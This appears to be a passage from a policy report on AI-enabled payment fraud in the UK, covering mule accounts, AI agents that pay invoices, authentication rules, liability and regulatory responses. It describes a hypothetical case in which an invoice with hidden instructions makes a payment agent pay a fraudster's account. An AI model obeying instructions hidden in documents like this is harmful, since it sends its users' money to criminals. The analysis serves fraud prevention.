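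Criminals who take small sums need many more victims. Stealing £50,000 in £50 payments requires 1,000 successful scams, and any victim could report the account. The receiving bank could also notice hundreds of strangers paying a new customer. Shops receive payments from many strangers too, however, and UK banks told Delesalle and Davey that fraudsters were using business accounts to raise payment limits and disguise what payments were for.

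### The supply of mule accounts

A program that can persuade people to invest could presumably also persuade them to lend out their bank accounts, so automated recruitment of mules is plausible, but none of the experiments tested it. UK banks told Delesalle and Davey about related practices. Some victims, coached by a fraudster, open an account in their own name and pay money into it, so a payee name check finds nothing wrong. Other customers pass on stolen money without knowing it is stolen. The banks have also seen deepfakes used to open accounts, and checking a signed chip would make this harder.

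Even if gangs recruit more mules, banks could keep the amount stolen from rising by freezing accounts faster. The amount a gang can move in a day is roughly the number of new accounts it obtains multiplied by the amount that passes through each before a bank freezes it. To use invented numbers again, a gang that gets 100 accounts a day and moves £40,000 through each can move £4 million a day. Doubling recruitment would raise that to £8 million, but freezing accounts fast enough to halve the amount that passes through each would bring it back to £4 million. Faster freezing works whether a person or a program recruited the mule, as long as someone or something identifies the account.

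### When an AI agent makes the payment

Customers are also beginning to use AI agents, programs that can do tasks such as finding a product and paying for it. A fraudster may then have to deceive only the software. *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, a December 2026 commentary by Arzu Abbasova for the British security think-tank RUSI, describes a case that did not go as far as automatic payment. After the shoe retailer Russell & Bromley went into administration, fraudsters built copies of its website, and in June a scam-checking service reported that ChatGPT was including some of them in its shopping answers.

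In Abbasova's second example, which is hypothetical, a small business lets an AI agent pay routine invoices. A fraudster sends an invoice with hidden instructions that make the agent pay a different account. The owner never sees a message from the fraudster, so a warning would have nobody to persuade.

An agent's payments would also make some of the bank's usual signals less useful. A pensioner would rarely pay three new companies at four in the morning, but an agent might do so routinely. PYMNTS's *Panel Weighs Who Pays When AI Agents Exceed Consumers’ Instructions* (2026) notes that a bank may also see what an agent spent but not what the shopper authorised. The law firm Freshfields (2026) warns that banks may lose some of their direct contact with customers, and that payment firms will have to work out how to verify an agent and check that its payments follow the payer's instructions.

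Someone also has to decide when the customer must confirm a payment. UK and EU rules require strong customer authentication, which usually means proving identity in two ways, such as a registered phone and a fingerprint. Pinsent Masons, another law firm, notes that the UK requirements were designed for payments that people start themselves. *An agent's purchase is not an MIT* (Berryman, 2026) explains that under the EU Council's position on new payment rules, a purchase an agent makes at the customer's request could not skip authentication by counting as a payment started by the merchant.

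In its *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), the UK government commits to replacing the detailed authentication rules with more flexible ones from the FCA. According to the law firm Linklaters, it also asks how consent, authentication and liability should change so that AI agents can make payments. Asking the customer to approve every purchase would keep a human check, but it would remove much of the convenience of using an agent and might teach people to tap "approve" without reading. It also would not stop a customer who believes the copied shoe shop is genuine from approving the payment.

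It is unclear who would bear the loss. In Abbasova's invoice example, the bank could argue that the owner authorised the payment by giving the agent permission to settle invoices, so the protection for unauthorised payments would not apply. The UK refund rule covers very small businesses, but it does not address cases where a criminal deceives the software instead of the owner. The owner might therefore have neither protection.

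Regulators have mostly identified problems to solve. The FCA plans a framework covering AI agents' identity, delegated authority, accountability and execution (PYMNTS, *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance*, 2026). Its November guidance tells firms to work out how to recognise an agent and establish what it may do, and to consider whether to accept its payments (Albu, *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services*, 2026).

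Payment companies have moved faster. The Payments Association's *Agentic commerce in UK retail* lists Visa's Agentic Ready programme, which started in March 2026 with the UK and Europe in its first phase, and an American Express scheme from April that includes purchase protection for agents' transactions. The payment company Stripe offers tokens that let an agent use a saved payment method without seeing the card details. Krauss (2026) writes in Stripe's *Three of the biggest fraud trends from MRC Vegas 2026* that the tokens can also carry risk signals, such as the likelihood that a card is stolen, but gives no results for fraud in agents' purchases.

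A record of the customer's instruction could replace some of the lost signals. If a customer asks for brown shoes under £150 and the agent tries to send £900 to a private account, a bank that can read the instruction has a good reason to stop the payment. With an ordinary transfer, the bank has to rely on what the customer says the money is for. The record would not help, though, if the agent paid a fake shop £120 for shoes that did not exist.

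### AI on the bank's side

Banks can use better AI too, such as the models in the Pay.UK pilot. Some UK banks told Delesalle and Davey that detection aimed at high-risk signs and at payment companies with fraud problems was starting to reduce both authorised and unauthorised fraud. Criminals can learn from failed attempts which payments a bank blocks, but a better language model does not give them the receiving bank's information about an account.

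AI might also help banks talk to victims. The FCA found that one firm relied heavily on standard chat scripts and missed chances to intervene in nearly all the cases reviewed. A system that responds to what the customer wrote, using facts such as other victims' reports or the lack of an investment licence, might do better, and it could phone the customer 11 times in six weeks at little cost. This use of AI is as speculative as AI coaching by scammers, and the scammer has the easier job. A romance scammer may have had months to win the victim's trust and warn them against the bank, while the bank usually gets involved only once the victim tries to pay.

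Even when an AI has completely convinced the victim, somebody has to receive the money, and persuading the victim does not help against a freeze on the receiving account. The AI may instead direct the victim to a cryptocurrency wallet, which anyone can create without an identity check. Victims who have to buy the cryptocurrency first usually still go through a bank or an exchange that could stop them.
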